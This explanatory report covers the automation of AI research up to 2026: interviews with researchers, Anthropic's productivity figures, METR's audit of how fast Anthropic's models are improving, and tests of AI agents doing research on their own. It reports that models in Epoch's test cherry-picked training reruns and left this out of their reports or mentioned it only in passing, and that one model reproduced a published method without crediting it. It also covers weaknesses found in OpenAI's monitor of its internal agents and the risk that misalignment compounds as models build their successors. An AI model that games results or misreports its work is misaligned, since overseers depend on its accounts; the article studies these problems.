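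A company researcher said that recursive self-improvement seems to improve "all capabilities across the board", in which case concerns about it would include all the other concerns about AI. Participants disagreed about this at the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe. Some found it self-evident that an AI able to do AI research could succeed at many other things, while others expected it to need new data and slow trial and error in each field. If the second group is right, large effects elsewhere would come some time after the automation of AI companies, and governments could use that time to respond.

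Concentration of power came up in six transcripts, although the abstract lists it among the concerns that researchers raised most often. A former company researcher feared that whoever automated AI research first would gain permanent control over AI's future. If a company automates its research six months before its rivals and then works ten times as fast, it makes five years' worth of progress before they automate theirs, assuming they learn nothing from it. In three transcripts, researchers doubted that companies could keep such an advantage, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other people make the same discoveries.

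In six interviews, researchers mentioned people losing their jobs or their relevance. The professor from China applied this to AI researchers themselves, saying that companies would no longer need so many of them and "You become irrelevant." In three interviews, researchers worried about commercial pressure to use such systems before they were safe.

### Company and university researchers on each other

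Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while those at universities more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Academics also made up much of the group that had little concern about the risks. All the company researchers said they discussed these scenarios regularly at work, and one was impressed that the company's leaders raised the dangers themselves. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem.

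Researchers on each side tried to explain the other side's views. A former company researcher thought the largest difference was that people inside companies had watched AI improve and had seen old arguments that progress would stop turn out to be wrong. A company researcher said academics felt unable to discuss the subject for fear of losing funding. A PhD student agreed that discussing it was professionally risky, because someone who raised it in a university could be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics said companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors.

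Hype is a weaker explanation for these interviews than for a company's press releases, because Field promised the researchers anonymity and they had little to gain from exaggerating. People can still sincerely come to believe what their employer needs them to believe. The argument that company researchers know more from experience is stronger. They see new models months before outsiders do, and six of Owen's eight interviewees doubted that AI would soon be able to run well-defined experiments and fix difficult bugs on its own. That doubt now looks too cautious. But company researchers have less of an advantage in judging whether gains will compound without people directing the work, because nobody at a company has seen that happen yet.

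Company researchers themselves mentioned another explanation, that people who expect AI to automate research leave universities to join AI companies. This could produce a wide gap even if nobody changed their mind. For example, a group of 100 graduates might include 30 who expect this automation and 70 who do not. If 20 of the believers and 10 of the doubters join companies, believers make up two thirds of the company staff but one seventh of those who stay behind.

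The four researchers who had left frontier companies offer a rough way to separate the effect of experience from that of a company salary. Their views on the path were mixed, which suggests that experience alone doesn't determine what researchers think. But four people are too few to show much, and doubters may be more likely to leave. The gap between company and university researchers may be wider than Field found, since many of the academics in the study worked on self-improvement themselves.

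Lack of familiarity with AI safety ideas may also play a part. Field had earlier surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, or people who aren't worried may see no reason to learn about them.

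Views also seem to vary by place, though the evidence is thin. The professor from China said that people there didn't think an intelligence explosion was possible, and that Chinese companies just wanted to make money from applications. Interviewees from Germany and Britain reported similar scepticism. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* describes a similar political divide, in which officials in Washington and Westminster are likely to laugh at an idea that worries researchers in San Francisco.

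Some researchers agree across the divide between companies and universities. In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues treat an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility and warn that society may adapt too slowly, that people may lose control of AI and that power may become less accountable. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, as well as the university researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dawn Song. Co-authors choose one another, so their agreement doesn't show that the two groups as a whole have moved closer together.

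### Red lines and transparency

Field asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. One example, from a 2024 meeting of scientists in Beijing, is that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The researchers were split on red lines, and even supporters saw problems with them.

A forecaster pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger. For instance, a government could ban systems that score above 90 percent on a particular test of AI research. Inspectors could easily check the score, but a dangerous system might score below the limit and a harmless one above it. The Beijing wording, by contrast, is so general that, read literally, it would cover an agent that adds a line to its own instructions reminding it to run the tests.

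Others doubted that anyone could enforce a red line without intrusive surveillance. Red lines are also hard to time, since a limit can come too early and block useful work, or too late to be of any use. One company researcher thought that AI might pass a threshold people now fear and that it would turn out to be "not that big of a deal". A former company researcher was more favourable, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule has the advantage that a company can't easily argue its way around it.

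Transparency was more popular. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all the researchers favoured it, but in the body they count five who clearly preferred it to rigid limits. Both may be true, because a researcher can want both transparency and red lines. The proposals included mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research, and more outside access to information about internal systems. Chan and colleagues also put visibility first among their recommendations.

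Transparency is easier to agree on partly because sceptics who expect reassuring reports can support it alongside believers who expect warnings. But the value of the reports depends on whether someone is ready to act on them. Toner and colleagues also report a concern from workshop participants with government experience that a strict legal duty might lead AI companies, which already share a good deal informally, to let their lawyers decide what to disclose.

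### Why new evidence may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues warned that better information might still leave the two sides in disagreement. If AI could do 30 percent of the tasks in AI research one year and 60 percent the next, someone who expects rapid progress would see a trend that soon reaches 100 percent. A sceptic could reply that the first tasks AI took over were unusually easy to describe and check, so fast progress through them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

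Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder that rises from engineering to running experiments, then having ideas, then setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, so evidence about those rungs may arrive only shortly before full automation, when it would be least useful as a warning. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how quickly AI moves from one rung to the next.

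Field asked researchers what would change their minds, and 22 of the interviews covered possible milestones. Several researchers chose METR's time horizon, which one company researcher expected to reach 40 hours after about five more doublings. Others chose a system that could write 10,000 lines of correct code, or one that could train a fair-sized language model with very little help. These milestones mostly test engineering, so someone who doubts AI's research judgement could see AI pass them all and remain unconvinced.

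The PhD student who doubted that AI could have groundbreaking ideas named a harder test, in which an AI system would have to propose a new approach to the later stages of training and show that it works on a model with about 30 billion weights. Another researcher, at a large technology company, wanted to see models get better at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on. Both tests concern the most advanced research skills, and the results will be harder to dismiss because the researchers named the tests in advance. Field could now ask the other interviewees whether the milestones that AI has passed since 2025 changed their minds, or whether they have replaced those milestones with harder ones.

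## Anthropic's account of AI building AI and METR's audit of it (2026)

The company researchers Field interviewed could see AI speeding up their own work, but outsiders had to rely on what those researchers chose to tell them. In June 2026 Anthropic published internal figures in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. METR followed in November with an audit of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic reports that each engineer produces eight times as much code as before, and METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled. Both figures could be right, because writing code is only one part of making a better model.

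### What Anthropic measured

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before the coding tool Claude Code came out in February 2025. As a count of lines, 80 percent is probably a little low, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author and other automatic tools produced some of the rest. The figure covers only who wrote the code, and engineers still direct and review the work.

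In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, after four years of little change. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff in March 2026 how much more they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2025 experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower (Kwa 2026).

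Those developers had older tools and less practice with them. For newer experiments, METR (2026) reports that more developers refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. Those who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most, so these experiments are likely to understate how much it helps, while surveys are likely to overstate it.

Anthropic also reports results from a fixed test, in which it gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The results show that Claude became much better at this kind of task within a year. They don't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times faster,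 because the size of the speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains.

Anthropic's most direct evidence on research judgement is also the easiest to misread. It comes from 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

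Anthropic had picked these moments because the human choice left room for improvement. On another 127 moments, in which the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers' choices left room for improvement in ten moments out of 100, Claude would have the better idea in about six of those ten and 18 of the other 90, or 24 in all. Researchers don't know at the time which kind of moment they are in, and one who always followed Claude would probably do worse overall. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than the 64 percent itself, because both models were tested on the same moments.

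In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. AI agents have done much worse on research questions that lack such a clear score.

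### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

As Claude wrote more code, Anthropic found that people could not review it fast enough. This is an instance of Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Take a project that lasts ten days, with five days spent on writing code and five on choosing experiments, reviewing and waiting for results. If AI writes the code eight times as fast, the first five days shrink to 0.625, but the other five remain. The project now takes 5.625 days, and

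10 / 5.625 ≈ 1.8,

so work that includes an eightfold speed-up in coding gets done 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic measured an eightfold rise in the amount of code, which this example treats as a rise in speed. An engineer who finishes projects 1.8 times as fast, and writes the same amount of code for each, merges only 1.8 times as much code. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, points out that code output could at most double if people once spent half their time coding and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions. Anthropic's rose eightfold, so its engineers must be writing much more code for each piece of other work. Some of the extra code may save researchers hours of thought, while some may be padding or tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

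Kwa therefore uses a standard formula from economics in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If the two matter equally, a researcher's output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times the output. The result changes little when Kwa varies how easily code can replace other work, but it depends on the quality of the code. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers who could use AI wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines for each task. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, its true output of code has risen about 4.4 times, and each researcher's output has only about doubled. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

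Even then, the company's research would not move 2.5 times as fast, because researchers also need compute for their experiments. Using a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that accounts for compute, Kwa calculates that a 2.8-fold rise in researchers' output would make research about 1.8 times as fast. The match with the ten-day project is a coincidence, but in both calculations an eightfold rise shrinks to less than a doubling.

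Anthropic accepts that people still decide what to try, which may be the most important part of the work, but replies that AI seldom advances through flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude is good at. Anthropic concludes that even if Claude never acquires good judgement, its evidence "still implies compounding acceleration". Under Amdahl's law, that acceleration could be large but would have a limit. If people keep 5 percent of the work and do it no faster than before, research can speed up at most 20-fold, however good AI becomes at the rest.

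### Three futures, and flaws that compound

Anthropic describes three ways this could continue. In the first, progress levels off, either because more compute and data cannot produce research judgement or because the world cannot build chips and power grids fast enough. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has begun to level off. It expects large changes even if AI stops improving. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in its first weeks of searching the world's most important software, and people already have trouble patching flaws as fast as AI finds them.

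In the second future, AI does most AI development while people set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Government services could improve greatly, but a government could also use the same systems to watch its whole population. Anthropic believes the evidence points towards this future. The third future is full recursive self-improvement, in which the pace depends largely on the supply of compute and people mainly oversee and check the AI systems' work.

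Anthropic is least certain about what would happen to alignment in the third future. Today's models occasionally act against their makers' wishes, and Anthropic fears that these failures "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control.

The essay does not explain how this would happen, but existing training methods suggest one route. A model that helps to train its successor might write practice problems, grade the answers and look for faults. If it slightly prefers answers that sound confident, its successor will learn to sound slightly overconfident, and will reward confidence a little more when it grades the next model's answers. A checker with the same preference is unlikely to notice the problem. Ord worried that an unaligned system might corrupt its successors on purpose, but this problem could arise without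 any model intending it.

The outcome depends on whether people and tests remove more flaws than each generation of models adds. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000 and the rate rises by half with every generation, the tenth successor will misbehave in about 58 tasks out of 1,000. If the rate halves instead, the tenth successor will misbehave in about one task out of a million.

There are reasons to hope for the second result. A more capable model should be better at finding faults, and Anthropic thinks models might discover solutions to alignment that people have missed, or have the wisdom to stop if they find none. But testers measure the flaws they know how to look for, and Anthropic concedes that people may be unable to build tools that show which way the trend is going. People still help build and test every generation, so nobody has yet observed a long chain of models that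 each built the next. This uncertainty is one reason Anthropic wants the world to have a way to slow AI development that every company can verify.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR was checking Anthropic's claims about automated research well before the audit. In a risk report for February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It found that Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

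By the summer, the possibility that Anthropic had overlooked in February had become the main question. In April the company had described the speed-up from AI as "well short of" a doubling. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

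The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

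### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff worked on the audit from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using Anthropic's internal data. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied records of test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The records covered models that Anthropic had not released, but METR neither asked to try those models nor was given the chance.

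METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index to combine results from many tests, because no single test can track progress for long. Early models fail nearly all of a hard test, and later models pass nearly all of an easy one. The index uses the combined results to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability, which puts models that took different tests on one scale.

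Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for uncertainty about which models to include or how to build the scale.

The choice of scale can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a student answers 50 exam questions correctly one year, 60 the next and 80 the year after. The student seems to have improved twice as fast in the last year, but if the last 20 questions were all about equally hard, a small improvement may have been enough to answer them all. Tests of AI have the same problem. When METR varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

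The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason, according to METR, is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do, which would make the lower figure less trustworthy.

METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a gradable result. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3. The judgement rests on more than the index, but METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR saw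 but could not describe, among other things, estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the redactions protected commercial secrets that could help other companies go faster, but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could make the problem worse. But without it, readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR has to stay on good enough terms with Anthropic to get access again. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also disclosed that, midway through the audit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making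 models more capable and making them safer.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can improve its models faster without help from AI, for instance by buying more compute or hiring better staff. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase.

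If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI would then have added 0.8, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. On those figures, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This calculation assumes that each cause adds to the pace independently, which may be wrong, since good new staff may also make better use of AI.

METR called the 80 percent figure a subjective guess, and Anthropic's employees did not agree on a number. One researcher told METR that staff now tried far more ideas, some of which would previously have gone untested because the code for each could take a day or two to write. Another said hiring was probably the largest cause of the speed-up. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave these polls little weight. Brinsa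 notes that even a quickly prepared experiment may have to wait for compute, and that running more experiments does not guarantee a useful result.

The pace of AI progress has also nearly doubled before, probably for a different reason. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, arrived at roughly the same time, and companies were making more use of reinforcement learning. So a doubled pace doesn't by itself show that AI is improving AI. But METR's comparison period began at about the time of that earlier jump, so reasoning models can't easily explain the new one as well. A sceptic would have to point to a different cause, or doubt that the second jump was as large as it looks.

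### Alarm and doubt

Anthropic had stated in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the audit, drew the most alarming conclusion from the audit, arguing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

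Cotra also estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if progress has doubled. Suppose better software and more training compute each used to add one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total to four units without buying compute any faster would require three units from software, triple its previous pace. Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments, and if these matter equally, tripling its pace takes nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten.

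Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold figure from the staff polls, but it is far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring. Kwa counted only help with coding, and the models improved in between, which may explain part of the difference. Any remaining difference must mean that one of the calculations is wrong or that AI contributed less to the doubling than METR thinks.

Cotra's claim about the threshold depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest pace the company kept up before AI contributed much to the research. METR compared the past year with a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company had kept up a faster pace before AI contributed much, its progress has less than doubled in the sense the policy requires.

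The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was equally alarmed but much less surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models make a lasting change much more likely and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so outsiders can't reproduce the most important part of the trend. Mowshowitz also stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so readers can't tell how hard METR looked or what it ruled out.

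In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant but doubts how far it applies to complicated real-world work, since much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. This is the best reason to doubt the audit, because choosing what to research is not such a task. METR itself reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

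A doubled pace also need not keep rising, and one year of faster progress can't show whether this one will.

### The company's interest in the claim

Anthropic benefits if people believe its product can build better products. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (Zhidongxi) hinted at this on the day the June essay appeared, in an article titled *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), roughly "AI giant about to go public urges you to pause AI research". METR's audit then came out in the month Anthropic planned to sell its shares. Anthropic chose which figures to put in the essay, and it used its own model as the judge for several of them.

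However, the safety policy gives Anthropic a reason to prefer a lower number. The policy requires the company to treat a doubling that AI plausibly caused as a warning sign, and an estimate just under twofold avoids that. When METR compared the two versions of the August report, it found that the public one played down the speed-up. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic simply exaggerates.

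Anthropic's leaders also seem to believe what they write. A month before the essay, Clark (2026) "reluctantly" estimated in *Import AI 455* that there was at least a 60 percent chance that AI would do AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. The forecast could still be wrong, but deliberate hype is a poor explanation for it. A better reason for caution is that Anthropic decides what outsiders may see, whatever its interests are.

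### OpenAI's research intern

The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 met a target that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set in October 2025. Altman had also set a target then of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and warned that the company might fail.

Other people normally choose an intern's problems and check the results. If the name is accurate, OpenAI has reached much the same stage as Anthropic, where Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment but people are still better at choosing the goal. That would also fit Lehane's statement in the same month that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening. The step from the first target to the second therefore depends largely on research judgement, the ability that Anthropic's evidence covers least.

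A company that hands research to AI agents also needs to monitor them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found weaknesses in the version that ran until 21 July. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, though METR has not verified this. Altman said in September that he supported letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Such evaluators could measure how much the intern speeds up OpenAI's research, as METR tried to do for Claude at Anthropic.

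## Tests of AI as an independent researcher (2026)

METR's audit found that the pace had roughly doubled at a company where people still directed most of the research. In 2026, other groups ran a harder test by giving AI agents a research question and letting them work on their own. The agents handled most of the engineering but produced little that an expert in the field would want. Sceptics of recursive self-improvement rely heavily on these results.

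### The questions of two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took its questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so that no model could have read the answers. One was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing time for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote each submission then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6.

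The personas paper scored 2 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data from inside the model and then concluded that none could work.

The agents repaired broken computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents also began with sensible ideas, similar to those the original authors started with.

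When their ideas ran into difficulty, the two agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, where a human researcher might have started again. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours and never looked for a seventh, though it had 110 hours left. Each could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and the reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

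The AI reviewer raised many of the complaints the human experts later made. If AI can judge research reliably, a company could train models to satisfy that judge, much as it now trains them to pass software tests. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

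Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Bias could turn a borderline paper into a rejection, but it can't explain why both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review. A more serious limitation is that nobody knows how much of the work at a frontier company resembles the research tested here. If most of it is improving a known score, as Anthropic's account of research suggests, agents could fail this test and still speed up AI development a great deal.

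### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a scored task in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the human method, called SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

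On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Compared over the same training time, it achieved 15 percent, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' own reports gave a better impression. Both models had rerun nearly identical training and kept the best results. This can make a useless training method look good, just as someone who rolls a die ten times and reports only the highest roll will report a six 84 percent of the time. Fable 5 wrote while working that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report omitted its own. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check everything such a system produced, which uses up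 some of the time it saves.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had been more honest than Epoch's, and gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The tasks may explain the difference, since Epoch's agents had to beat a number and the others had to write a convincing paper.

Newer models, probably trained on the SDPO paper, came out before Epoch had finished testing. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not credit the source. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original, so knowing the idea was not enough to do so. This complicates the view, common among the researchers Field interviewed, that carrying out ideas will be easier for AI than having them.

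The test may be unfair to the models in two ways. First, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to help with frontier AI development, which is why Kirgis and colleagues did not use it. If those limits applied here, Fable 5's failure understates what the underlying model can do. Second, people published SDPO because it worked. Many skilled researchers who tried to invent a training method would also fail, and a fairer comparison would include their attempts.

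### Low apples and high apples

Agents have nevertheless improved on the best human work on some well-studied problems. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation for this contrast, comparing an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches.

Take a tree with 100 apples, 60 of them within the robot's reach. Each day the robot picks half of the reachable apples that remain, and a person working on an identical tree picks a tenth of all the apples that remain. After three days the robot has left about 48 apples and the person about 73. But the robot can never leave fewer than 40, and on the ninth day the person overtakes it. When they work on the same tree, the rule is

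share of apples left = λe^(−*r*ₐ*x*ₐ − *r*ₕ*x*ₕ) + (1 − λ)e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ),

where λ is the share within the robot's reach (here 0.6), *x* is the effort that the agent (a) or the human (h) puts in, and *r* is how fast each finds apples. The agent's effort appears only in the first term, because it does nothing for the apples at the top.

A second robot of the same height therefore adds very little. A taller robot that can reach 80 of the original 100 apples makes further progress, but it stops once it has picked those. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that in March 2026 an agent could improve a well-studied program by as much as a professional could in a week, or perhaps a month, but that running the agent twice would not double the gain.

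The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent work for two days on the code that trains a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for an improvement of about 11 percent. Karpathy called the changes real but not groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, Muon, a training technique invented by people, cut the time by 21 percent, while two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1 percent each. The comparison somewhat favours people, because Muon dates from the contest's first year, when more improvements were left to find.

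An intelligence explosion is still possible under the model. Better agents can help build more capable ones, and progress sustains itself if each doubling of the agents' time horizon leads to more than one further doubling in the next generation. This is much like Yudkowsky's condition that *k* be above 1. Whether it holds depends on how many easy improvements remain at each time horizon, which nobody has measured. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and the way a human discovery can bring new improvements within an agent's reach.

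### Whether discoveries have sped up

If agents were already making important advances by themselves, the total number of discoveries should be rising faster than before. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for this acceleration in public records.

Reports of computer security flaws rose sharply in 2026. People reported nine flaws in cURL, a common tool for transferring data, in all of 2025, and 36 in 2026 by late June. For the encryption software OpenSSL, the count rose from six in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. Many of the new flaws are minor, though. One database recorded 45 percent more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more that attackers had used.

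METR judged that mathematical discovery had probably sped up, but found this hard to measure. The number of combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, but paper counts don't measure how much people have learned. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including one from Stephen Smale's list for the twenty-first century.

The third group of records, the closest to AI research, covers seven long-running efforts to make programs better or faster, such as the chess engine Stockfish and the contest in which Muon appeared. None had clearly accelerated. This may be because people spent far more on using AI to find security flaws, or because AI is worse at improving programs. AI companies may also be keeping their best improvements secret, which would fit what METR later found inside Anthropic.

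One of the seven, which tracked the exponent of matrix multiplication, was out of date by the autumn. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. People had proved every advance up to August, and since 2010 they had lowered the record by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. In October OpenAI published a faster method that its AI had found, and in November it released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

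### Measuring work that has no answer key

Estimates of time horizons have become less precise as models have improved. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best models would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. A tenfold rise in time horizon also does not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between two and thirty minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours.

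In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. So models are improving at this work too, but Matt Putz of METR expects that a trend will remain hard to establish.

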